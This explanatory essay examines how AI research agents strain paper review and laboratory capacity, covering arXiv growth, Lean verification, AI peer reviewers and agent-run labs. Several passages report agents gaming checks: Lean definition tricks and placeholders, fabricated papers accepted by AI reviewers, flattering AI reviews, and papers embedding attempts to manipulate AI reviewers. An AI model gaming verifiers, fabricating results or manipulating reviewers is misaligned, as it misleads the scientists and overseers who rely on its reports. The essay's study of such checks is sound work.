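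The formula assumes that papers arrive independently at random times, that one team checks them one at a time, and that most checks are short while a few take very long. It also assumes that the arrival and checking rates stay constant, that nobody withdraws a paper, and that no paper comes back for a second round. Real journals and conferences break most of these assumptions. For example, conference deadlines make papers arrive in bunches, which lengthens the wait. If every check took the same time, the average wait at 9.5 arrivals would be about one week instead of two. But under any of these conditions, a backlog builds up once more papers arrive than reviewers can check.

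Faster checking helps a great deal when reviewers are nearly overloaded. If new tools let them check 20 papers a week instead of 10, and submissions stayed at 9.5 a week, the average time a paper spends in review would fall from two weeks to less than a day. The gain would be much smaller if submissions also doubled. Without faster checking, reviewers could still check at most 10 papers a week, no matter how many papers agents wrote.

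### How fast the load is growing

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists usually post new papers on the preprint server arXiv. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, found in its records that submissions had grown by about 9% a year for three decades. They reached a monthly record of 40,363 in September 2026. From 2023 to 2025, the growth above the long-term rate came from computer science, where AI research was booming. Since December 2025, submissions outside computer science have also run 17% above their earlier trend.

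Mathematics grew most, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later (excluding papers also listed under computer science). The number of single-author papers also rose. In the first nine months of 2026, it was 70% higher in mathematics and 71% higher in condensed matter physics than in the same period of 2025. In quantitative biology it rose by 44%, even though the field's total output fell.

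Contaldi's explanation is that in late 2025 AI companies released models that can work autonomously for long periods, and that these help most where a researcher can do the whole project at a desk. In particle physics, for example, theoretical papers sped up in 2026 but experimental ones did not. The explanation fits poorly with the only available survey, in which mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular agentic coding tool. Contaldi answers that what the tools can do in a field matters more than how many people have adopted one product. His method doesn't try to detect AI-written text, so it can't show which papers agents helped write, or whether the additional papers are any good.

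For his own paper, an AI agent working under his direction collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in about 3.75 hours. He thinks the work would otherwise have taken him at least a week.

Conferences face a similar load. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports that submissions to the NeurIPS main track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 30,709 in 2026.

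Preprint servers don't referee papers, but they rely on volunteers to screen submissions and have begun to limit what they accept. SocArXiv, a social science server, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to ease the pressure on its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026). arXiv began requiring proof of peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science because, The Decoder reports, many of the review articles it received were little more than annotated bibliographies. It also threatens to suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output. Citations of non-existent papers are one example of the evidence arXiv would need (CERN Courier, 2026). In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcome the ban but doubt that arXiv can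 enforce it at scale.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Like the NIH cap on grant applications, the limit stops extreme cases but does little about a general rise. Contaldi calculates that two-thirds of the growth in mathematics came from an increase in the number of authors, most of whom wrote one or two papers. Only 23.5% of September's mathematics papers had an author with three or more papers that month, so at most that share could have run into the limit. By 23 October, arXiv had received 14% more papers than in the whole of October 2025.

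*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how two engineers at Purdue University built up a backlog by themselves. They gave groups of commercial coding agents a topic or a whole field, a collection of papers and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within a few weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month, the agents produced material for 45 papers in optimisation and physical science, and proposals for eight programmes of laboratory experiments.

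Gusev and Bernal Neira assume that each of these 53 items would take three working days to check. That comes to about 160 days, or more than seven months of work for one person. If the agents worked for four weeks, keeping pace with them would have taken eight full-time reviewers. A careful check of a full paper probably takes longer than three days, so the total may be higher. The two have found no major scientific error so far, but they have not finished checking.

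Ordinary users of AI also spend time checking its output. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists. Among those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time on checking, while the other 54% kept at least three-quarters of the time they had saved.

Forecasts of a much wider gap rest on weak evidence. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) calculates that the gap between scientific output and the capacity to check it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years. The calculation treats the length of the tasks agents can complete as if it measured how much they produce, and assumes that checking never gets faster.

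### What each kind of check can miss

Researchers can check a result in several ways, which differ in cost and in the mistakes they let through.

| Method | Main cost | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Turning the argument into code, then reading the formal statement | Whether the statement matches the claim, and whether the claim is new or useful |
| Rerunning code | Computing time, and getting everything the code needs | Whether the code tests the claim, and which other results the author left out |
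| AI review | Minutes of computing | Missing information, and mistakes that author and reviewer share |
| Human review | Hours or days of an expert's time, often after a long wait | Much of the detail, including code that the reviewer never runs |
| Replication | Often as much as the original study | Faulty assumptions that both studies make |

A formal proof is the strongest of these checks. The author writes the proof as code in a proof assistant such as Lean, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. Nobody has to trust the agent that wrote the proof, because the program rejects an invalid step however convincing the agent's explanation sounds. Formalising a proof used to be slow. For the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, it took more than a decade. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that in September 2026 OpenAI needed 17 hours to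 formalise and check its agents' proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the 722 mathematics manuscripts from its unreleased model. Mathematicians don't have to check each step of these proofs, but they do have to check whether Lean verified the right statement. A definition may not mean what its author intended, or a theorem's conditions may be impossible to meet, in which case the theorem is true but applies to nothing. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a case from the theory of gases in which Lean accepted a statement about a class of functions, and a human reader then noticed that the class contained only the function that is zero everywhere.

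Agents also find shortcuts. In one swarm that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a trick in a definition rather than a real proof. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs for using a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. The placeholder is easy to catch, since Lean can list every assumption a proof relies on. A trick in a definition doesn't appear on that list, because it changes what the statement means while the proof is still valid.

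Comparing a statement with its intended meaning still takes far less time than reading the whole proof. As an illustration, if reading each proof took three working days, one mathematician would need almost ten years to check 722 manuscripts. If comparing each statement took half a day, the job would take a little over a year and a half. The shorter time would apply only to manuscripts with a formal proof, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

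A proof assistant can't check whether a result answers the intended question. It could have removed the 137 flawed solutions from Aletheia's 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems, but it would have accepted the 50 that were correct answers to something other than the intended problem. In physics, Lean can confirm that an equation follows from a model of a gas, but not that real gases behave like the model.

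For most other computational research, the closest substitute is to run the author's code again. This often fails for mundane reasons. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code behind 204 papers in the journal *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. Agents ought to do better, since software can record everything it does, but the records are often not released. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released what others would need to reproduce a run. Missing items included the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

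A rerun also can't reveal the experiments that an author left out. Suppose an agent tests 20 useless ideas, each with a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. The chance that at least one does is about 64%. Rerunning the lucky experiment with the same seed gives the same misleading result. In an evaluation of two AI research systems that Mo describes, the evaluators found this kind of selection, along with leaked test data and badly chosen benchmarks and measures. They needed the logs and code of the whole project to find these faults, which are easy to miss in the finished paper. Mo therefore wants research software to record every trial automatically. Human scientists could rarely keep such a complete record, so this check might work better on agents than on people.

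Human reviewers catch fewer errors than many people assume. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had planted in a manuscript, and training the reviewers hardly helped. Replication, which means repeating a study with new data, can expose problems that reviewers cannot find by reading the paper. When large projects repeated published studies that had already passed human review, they confirmed 36% of the results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. But replicating every paper would cost too much, especially if agents write several times as many.

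### How good AI reviewers are

AI review is the obvious way to increase checking capacity, and many reviewers already use it. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a detector's estimate that about 21% of the reviews at the 2026 ICLR conference were entirely AI-generated. It also mentions an agent that wrote referee reports on three finance papers in under two minutes each. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, banned some reviewers from using AI. The essay *AI's latest casualty* reports that in March 2026 the conference rejected about 500 submissions because reviewers linked to them had broken the ban.

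Other organisations have chosen to use AI in peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, and *Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes that academic journals use a trained language model as their first reviewer.

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, was the first conference with AI agents as both main authors and reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models scored each of the 253 complete papers from 1 to 6. A human expert who had not seen the AI reviews then reviewed the 79 papers with the best average scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

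| AI reviewer | Average score for all papers | Average distance from the human score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

A gap of about one point is respectable, since human reviewers often disagree too. Gemini's scores were much further off, and it sometimes gave flattering reviews. It called one paper "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that the authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only favourable results. Human experts read only papers that the AI reviewers had rated highly, so we can't tell from this comparison how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

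The conference also searched the web for every reference. More than half of the papers had at least one reference that the search could not find. This check needs no scientific judgement, but it catches a mistake that human reviewers rarely look for. The organisers also found two papers that contained attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers.

More recent tests measure how many known mistakes an AI reviewer finds. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and affected the mathematics, numbers, citations or general argument. Twelve AI reviewers then looked for them.

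The choice of model made the largest difference. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions helped the two weaker models considerably but made little difference to GPT-5.5.

Tools also helped. Given the same detailed instructions, Claude found 79.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading alone and 91.1% when it could run code and look things up. Citation errors were harder to catch. In astrophysics, most systems caught at most about a quarter of them, while Skepthical, a reviewer that always fetches the cited papers, caught 46.7%. Skepthical had the best overall result in astrophysics (70.6%), and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions had the best in machine learning (81.1%).

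These scores are well above those of human reviewers in the older trials, but they aren't directly comparable because the errors, papers and scoring were different. Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical themselves. AI models planted the errors and judged whether a reviewer had found them, and a person checked this scoring on only one paper.

AI reviewers seem to have the most trouble noticing when information is missing. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A reviewer can spot a wrong number by comparing it with another, but has to know what a paper should contain to notice that something is missing. Litvak didn't count false alarms,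 and pooling several reviewers probably increases them.

Deliberate deception is also harder to deal with than accidental mistakes. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents wrote up research they had never done, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of the fabricated papers. Some of these reviewers raised doubts about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. An editor who looked only at the scores would miss these doubts, which are the most useful part of such reviews.

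### Whether AI can vouch for AI

A natural objection to AI review is that it only moves the problem of trust from the author to the reviewer. If people can't trust an AI author, it is hard to see why they should trust an AI reviewer made from a similar model. They could ask another AI to check the reviewer, but then they would have to trust that one.

Human peer review faces the same regress in principle. Mo argues that reputation and sanctions stop it in practice, because people who vouch for bad work can lose their standing, whereas an agent has no standing to lose. Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that anyone can measure an agent's record directly, which is a better basis for trust than a reputation that people rarely test. They still want a person or an institution to answer for decisions based on an AI's review. Mo's objection is therefore much weaker if somebody measures how often the agents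 are wrong. Three methods make this measurement easier or reduce the need to trust any single model.

One method is to use reviewers that make different mistakes. If each reviewer independently missed 30% of errors, three together would miss 2.7%, and nine would miss about 2 in 100,000. In practice, AI reviewers often miss the same things. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that it was worth only about two independent votes. Two independent reviewers with a 30% miss rate would still miss 9% of errors. Litvak's pooled result shows that using several systems helps, but more reviewers of the same kind soon add little.

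Another method is to replace opinions with checks that a computer can execute. Trust then rests on a program that people can inspect, as it does with Lean. Zhu and Wu apply this idea to physics in Simjecture, a system in which agents test conjectures by running simulations. Before an agent can report a counterexample, a separate AI reviewer must agree that the simulation is accurate enough. A second reviewer then judges the scientific conclusion. The system records the code and results of every run, and an agent can't approve its own claims. If an agent revises a failed hypothesis, only runs made after it registers the new prediction count as support.

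In one Simjecture study, a reviewer refused to consider a claim until the agent repeated the simulation on a finer grid. In another, the agents did not resolve a conjecture about X-rays from an electrically compressed plasma, because their measurement could not separate the process in question from other sources of heat. A system that rewarded finished papers might have reported a discovery instead.

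Checking programs can contain mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents first reported proven bounds for 269 of 289 standard optimisation problems. Another agent then found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs, only 188 of the old results passed, and new calculations brought the total to 203. Lean's developers reduce this risk by keeping the core program small enough for people to audit.

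The third method is to check a random sample of what the AI has accepted. If experts examine 30 accepted papers chosen at random and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of all the accepted papers contain one. If they examine 300 and find none, the limit falls to about 1%. The required sample size is nearly the same whether the AI accepted ten thousand papers or a million, so this check works with any number of agents.

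Even so, checking a sample of 300 papers at three days each would take one person about four years, and someone would have to repeat the check whenever the models changed. The experts also miss errors. If they notice only one in three, finding none in 300 papers shows only that the true error rate is below about 3%.

An AI reviewer with a known error rate could still take over much of the work of human reviewers. Suppose that 20 of every 100 papers contain a serious error, and that the AI flags 70% of those and 10% of the sound ones. People would read the 22 flagged papers. The other 78 would go through, and six of them, about 8%, would contain a serious error. In the earlier queue with 9.5 papers a week, only about two would reach the human reviewers, and the average wait would fall from two weeks to less than a day. A field might accept that error rate for minor results but not for the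 evidence behind a new drug.

Mo suggests such a division, in which software checks everything, people inspect random samples and suspicious cases, and high-stakes work gets full human review. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) would instead divide the work by type of question. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and a machine-verifiable appendix of any length. People would read the brief and judge whether the research was worth pursuing, while AI models checked the record of the experiments. This would save reviewers from reading long papers, but it relies on the appendix being complete, and Litvak's test suggests that AI is worst at noticing what is missing.

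### Free to write, costly to read

The queue formula assumes that someone eventually checks every paper, but readers can also skip a paper or believe it without checking. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models how these choices change when writing a paper takes almost no effort.

In the model, each author has a reputation ρ, which is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A correct result is worth *V* to a reader who uses it, and a wrong one does damage *D*. The reader chooses between three options:

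- Ignoring the paper brings 0.
- Trusting it without a check brings ρ*V* − (1 − ρ)*D* on average.
- Checking it, and using it only if it is correct, brings ρ*V* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of the check.

Checking is better than ignoring if ρ is above *c*/*V*, and better than trusting if ρ is below 1 − *c*/*D*. Readers therefore check authors with middling reputations, ignore those below them and trust those above. The table shows this with *V* = 1 and *D* = 2.

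| Cost of a check | Readers ignore authors below | Readers trust authors from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.67 or more | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When papers become easier to write, authors write more of them, but readers have no more time than before. Checking a paper takes as much work as it used to, and that time is now taken from a larger number of other papers. Eventually readers check only a tiny share of the papers and rely on reputation for the rest. Papers by unknown authors then go unread, however good they are, and nobody checks papers by famous authors.

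If the model is right, cumulative advantage would return even among agents that don't care about fame, because readers would use the reputation of an agent's owner to decide what to believe. Kuhle offers no data on AI-written papers, but mentions an experiment in which human reviewers received the same paper under different names. Of the reviewers who saw a Nobel laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw a junior co-author's name.

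AI can reverse the trend if it reduces the effort of checking papers faster than it reduces the effort of writing them. If writing a paper takes a tenth of the effort it used to, checking one must take less than a tenth of the attention it used to before readers will consider authors they previously ignored. A two-minute AI review easily meets this condition if readers can rely on it. If they have to rerun the code and compare the definitions themselves, the review probably doesn't meet it.

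Readers might also stop reading individual papers and ask an AI what the literature concludes. In Kuhle's model, a share *s* of the papers repeats the answer of one AI. The rest are careful, independent studies, each correct with probability *q*, and the summary reports the majority view. When the AI is wrong, only careful papers can be right, so the summary is right only if *q*(1 − *s*) is more than one half, or equivalently if *s* is below 1 − 1/(2*q*). If careful papers are right 80% of the time, the summary starts to repeat the AI's mistakes once more than 37.5% of papers repeat its answer.

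AI referees lower that threshold if they favour papers that agree with them. If the referee accepts every paper that shares its answer but only half of those that disagree, the threshold falls from 37.5% to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter of the dissenting papers, the summary repeats the AI's mistakes even if AI wrote none of the literature. The model exaggerates the danger because in it all AI-written papers make the same mistake and the referee ignores whether a dissenting paper is right. A referee that reran the code might notice when a dissenting paper was right.

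Kuhle's remedy is to let the summaries draw on preprints that no referee has filtered, so that dissenting results still count. This brings the threshold back up to 37.5% but no higher. It also depends on preprint servers staying open to everyone, which the volume of papers is making harder. For example, arXiv requires peer review for some computer science papers before it will post them, which brings back the filter the remedy is meant to avoid.

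## Waiting for laboratory tests

A computer can check a proof or rerun a program, but a claim about a drug, a crop or a battery has to be tested in a laboratory. An agent working in biology, chemistry or materials science may finish its reasoning in days and then wait months to learn whether it was right.

Laboratory tests take time partly because physical processes, such as cell growth or the course of a disease, are slow, and partly because researchers have to wait for access to instruments, staff, materials or volunteers. Only the wait for access is an institutional friction. A funder can shorten it by buying a second microscope, but more money can't shorten a study of five-year survival to one year.

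| What researchers test | Physical time | Wait for access |
|---|---|---|
| A drug on cultured cells | Days or weeks for the cells to grow | Trained staff, the right compounds, a free instrument |
| A drug for a chronic disease | Years of following patients | Volunteers, trial sites and approval |
| A drought-resistant crop | One or more growing seasons | Fields in several climates |
| A theory in particle physics | Time to record enough collisions | A place at one of very few accelerators |

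Several of these examples come from *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who see access to laboratories as a central problem for automated science.

Suppose a laboratory wants to test 30 drugs, has room for five at a time and needs two weeks for each batch. The work takes twelve weeks. With room for all 30 it would take two, so ten of the twelve weeks are spent waiting for laboratory space. More room can't shorten the two weeks that each test takes. If the researchers want to see the first results before choosing the next drugs, they need at least four weeks, however large the laboratory is.

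### More ideas than tests

Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, tried to measure the effect of AI on this wait in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a report from September 2026. They surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, and also analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of 2,690 specialised scientific models. (The same survey produced the figures on how much of the saved time scientists spend checking AI output.)

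The respondents said that AI saved them about seven hours a week. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Some of those later stages are outside the laboratory. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly a quarter of respondents said their constraints were in physical experiments or data collection, a share that was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

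These are respondents' own estimates rather than measured times. The researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and 77% said they used AI frequently or intensively.

A bottleneck can also move without anything getting slower. If planning takes six weeks and the experiments take four, planning is the bottleneck. Once AI cuts planning to one week, the experiments become the bottleneck, even though the project now takes five weeks instead of ten. The growing backlog is a better sign of trouble, but only if the waiting ideas are worth testing. Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study, told Gamble that the researchers did not look specifically at the quality of those ideas, though he suspects that many are worth considering. The published answers also don't separate physical time from waits for access, so we can't tell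 from them how much of the backlog a funder could clear.

Google has a commercial interest in the results. Engadget's *Google debuts AI-powered tools to optimize scientific research workflows* (2026) reports that Google is offering its business customers Gemini for Science, a collection of tools that includes a hypothesis generator. A saving of seven hours a week helps Google sell these tools. The backlog is less helpful, but it means the remaining problem is in laboratories that somebody else has to pay for. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) had already urged governments to invest in facilities for testing ideas from AI. A survey of randomly chosen scientists, combined with laboratories' booking records, would be more convincing.

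### From hypothesis to bench

A drug search by FutureHouse's Robin system shows which steps of research take the most time. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system looked for an existing drug that might treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

Robin started with only the name of the disease. It reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms and chose one, which was to help a layer of cells behind the retina swallow and clear debris. It also chose a way to measure this in a dish. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it suggested 30 drugs, and a language model ranked them by comparing 300 random pairs.

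Human researchers then obtained the compounds for the top five suggestions and did the laboratory work. Robin had proposed feeding the cells labelled fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. This avoided a wait for materials but made the test less realistic, since these cells don't swallow beads in the eye.

The cells had to grow until they covered the bottom of their wells and then mature for seven more days. The test itself took about four hours, one with the drug alone and three with the beads. An instrument then measured the glow of each cell. Robin's data analysis agent, Finch, found that a compound called Y-27632 had worked. Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity and suggested a new set of drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which was already approved in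 Japan for glaucoma.

Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, say they went from the first idea for Robin to submitting the paper in two and a half months. The laboratory tested fifteen candidates in that time, or about six a month. It could probably have tested more, because the team was also building the software.

Even if Robin had read and ranked instantly, each round would still have needed more than a week for the cells. A laboratory can avoid some of that wait by growing the next batch while the agent analyses the last one. The start-up Capable reduces waiting in a similar way by keeping animals and veterinarians on standby. Repurposing existing drugs also saves time, because researchers can order them from a catalogue, whereas a chemist would first have to make a new molecule.

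The result came quickly, but it is less solid than it may seem. Finch calculated that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, but a human analysis of the same experiment put the increase at 1.75-fold. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions, but they confirmed only the direction of the effect, not its size. FutureHouse has since added tests on cells from human donors, and the work appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. Nature Asia notes that the treatments would still need further preclinical tests and clinical trials. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls biomedical tests slow, costly and only partly informative, and measuring how many beads cells in a dish take up is a fair example.

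Google's Co-Scientist works in a similar way. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament, while scientists set the goal and can intervene. Among other things, Co-Scientist suggested trying existing drugs against a type of leukaemia, and some of them then killed cancer cells in laboratory tests.

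Co-Scientist's best-known success concerns how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had found the answer after most of a decade's work but had not yet published it. Google DeepMind says that Co-Scientist proposed the same answer within two days and ranked it first among five. The comparison is a little unfair to the team, because its decade of work produced the evidence as well as the idea. Even with Co-Scientist's answer from the start, the team would still have had to do the decisive experiments, although it could have done them first and skipped some dead ends.

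### Choosing what to test

A laboratory with a fixed number of benches can discover more by testing better candidates. If 5% of candidates work, it needs 20 tests on average for each success. A ranking that raises the rate to 20% cuts this to five, the same gain as building three more laboratories of the same size. The gain is limited because even a perfect ranking requires one test per success.

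The most encouraging evidence comes from Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who was looking for existing drugs to treat liver scarring. He chose two drugs and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. With only five drugs, however, someone who picked three at random would have had a 30% chance of including both that worked. Peltz and Penadés also co-authored the Co-Scientist paper, so neither case is an independent trial.

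Ghareeb and colleagues compared Robin's rankings with those of human experts. On average, 7.25 of the ten hypotheses that its AI judge ranked highest were also in the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair of hypotheses twice, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. This shows that the judge is consistent and ranks hypotheses much as the experts do, but Peltz's experience shows that an expert's favourites can all fail. A better test would give a laboratory some high-ranked and some low-ranked candidates without saying which were which.

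Better rankings also need records of what has failed. Companies keep many failed experiments to themselves, and academics seldom publish theirs. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models and reading the same public literature may keep proposing the same dead ends. An agent can write up a failure with little effort, which removes one reason failures go unreported, but a company still gains nothing by warning its rivals.

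A ranking can also favour safe ideas over important ones. About half of the respondents in the Google study said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If an agent scores ideas mainly by how easy they are to test, the laboratory will have more successes, but they will be less important.

Simulation can remove weak candidates before laboratory testing. Suppose that ten of 1,000 candidates work, and that a simulation passes eight of those ten but only 10% of the others. The laboratory then tests 107 candidates and finds eight that work. It needs about 13 tests for each success instead of 100, but it misses two working candidates.

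The filter lets through more bad candidates if agents design them to pass it. Every simulation simplifies reality, and Tomašev and colleagues note that agents are good at finding solutions that score well without meeting the real objective. If half of the bad candidates passed, the laboratory would have to run 503 tests to find the same eight successes. Old medical records are also an imperfect filter, because they can show that patients who took a drug did better, but not that the drug was the reason.

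### Robots, rented laboratories and new buildings

Robots can carry out some experiments from start to finish. *Machine Learning-Empowered Electromagnetic Wave Absorbing Materials* describes the A-Lab at Berkeley, where AI proposes a material, robots mix and heat the powders, and an X-ray instrument identifies the product. The AI then plans the next attempt. The A-Lab has made several new inorganic materials without human intervention, but according to the review, no complete system of this kind is known for electromagnetic wave absorbing materials.

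A robot that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a technician. In Robin's experiment, it could have handled far more plates of cells, but the cells would still have needed a week to mature. Robots therefore increase the number of tests much more than they shorten each one. The number of results per week that another laboratory can reproduce would be a better measure of output than hours of operation, because a robot can process contaminated samples all night.

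James Zou, who builds research agents at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. These laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Some experiments are dangerous to automate, such as making a new battery material that might explode.

An agent without a laboratory could send its experiments to one. Contract research organisations already run tests for a fee, mainly in biotechnology, and some automated laboratories accept instructions from software. But the instructions have to be complete. In 2025 the AI system Robin produced only outlines of experiments, so a scientist had to fill in the details. Much of the skill needed to make an experiment work has also never been written down, such as how to keep a difficult cell line alive.

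Governments and companies can also build more capacity. Google DeepMind says that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in facilities, and lists several efforts to help:

- The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of laboratories.
- Britain has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory and has asked for ideas for automated laboratories.
- Google DeepMind has built its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and pays independent scientists to test hypotheses that its agents helped to produce.

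When a laboratory is almost overloaded, a small increase in capacity can shorten the wait a great deal, as it can with reviewers, until agents send enough new hypotheses to fill the added capacity. Somebody also has to decide who may use a new facility. Large shared laboratories usually ask for written proposals, so scientists could compete for instrument time much as they compete for money.

Some resources are hard to expand at any price. A large accelerator takes years to build, and a few countries dominate the supply of rare earth elements. Clinical trials need volunteers, who could become scarcer if AI agents design treatments for ever narrower groups of patients. Each trial would then have fewer people to recruit from and might take longer to fill. AI can help by searching health records for suitable patients, but it can't persuade people who distrust doctors or live far from a hospital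 to take part.

### Buying a place in the queue

Tomašev and colleagues propose allocating scarce laboratory resources through markets in which agents bid. An agent would first register its hypothesis to prove that it had the idea. Other agents would then bet computing credits on whether the hypothesis was sound and practical to test. A laboratory could buy a licence to test it, and if the experiment succeeded, software would automatically pay the agent's side a share.

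Agents would also bid for equipment, which is hard to sell item by item because an experiment needs several things at once. Suppose a spectrometer slot and a rare compound are worth 100 to an agent together, but nothing separately. The agent buys the slot for 60, then finds that the compound costs 70. It must either pay 130 in total for something worth 100 or waste the slot. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a combinatorial auction, in which the agent can bid 100 for the whole package. If other bidders offer more for the separate parts, the agent loses the auction but pays nothing. However, 20 items can form more than a million packages, so finding the best combination of bids takes a lot of computing.

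Automatic payment also requires proof that the experiment took place. Under the proposal, instruments would sign their measurements cryptographically, which makes the data hard to alter afterwards. A signature can't show that somebody put the right compound into the machine, so the laboratory would need other checks.

Prices have advantages over grant panels. An auction can close in seconds, and each bid commits money, which discourages agents from submitting thousands of weak requests. More importantly, auctions waste less effort. Losing grant applicants can't recover the time they spent writing, but losing bidders keep their money, and the laboratory can use the winners' payments to buy another spectrometer. Investors can also see from high prices which equipment is scarce.

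But a company or funder must give each agent its budget, and researchers will compete for those budgets as they now compete for grants. The market would make competition for laboratory time much less wasteful, but it would move the competition for funds to an earlier stage.

It would also favour owners who can pay more. A company with a promising cancer drug can outbid a university group that studies a tropical disease or a question with no commercial use. Betting on hypotheses has the same bias, because owners with more credits have more influence on the price. And if laboratories test only the highly rated ideas, they will never test the ones that agents underrate because they share a model's prejudices, so those agents will never lose a bet by underrating them.

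Tomašev and colleagues expect most of these problems and propose remedies. Governments would run computing reserves for basic research, and a small levy on commercial licences would support it. Charities would promise in advance to pay for treatments for neglected diseases, and an agent that found one might earn a voucher for priority access to public computers. They also accept that the state would still have to give grants, because experiments cost money long before anyone can judge their value. Each remedy needs a person or an institution to decide which research counts as basic, which diseases count as neglected and how much to spend on them, and scientists who want a share would have strong reason to apply.

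## Legal approval and safety pauses

A scientist who has laboratory space may still lack permission to run an experiment. Some approvals are required no matter who does the research, because they protect patients, animals or the public. These matter most to AI agents working in biology and medicine. Other rules exist because the researcher is an AI, and they affect AI research most because agents in that field help build their own successors.

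### Permission that everyone needs

In the United States, an ethics board must approve most federally funded studies on people before they start, and another committee reviews animal experiments. A company that wants to test a new drug in people must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. Blekhman also lists biosafety approval for work with pathogens, permission to use protected genomic data, and contracts for sharing data and materials, which universities' lawyers pass back and forth. He says these all take many months, though he gives no measurements.

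An agent can shorten the applicant's part of this work by drafting the study plan and the consent form, checking both against the rules, and answering a committee's questions within minutes. It can't make the committee's decision or shorten the follow-up a regulator asks for.

Suppose an application takes three weeks to prepare and the committee needs eight weeks to decide. An agent that prepares it in a day cuts the total from eleven weeks to a little over eight. If the committee meets once a month and asks for a change, even an instant reply has to wait for the next meeting. Committees could also get slower if agents send them more applications, as has happened to funders.

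Institutions can remove more of the delay than agents can. The start-up Capable had its animal protocols approved in advance, and universities could agree on standard contracts for sharing data. But advance approval covers only the experiments it describes, so an agent that redesigns its study every day would soon need new approval.

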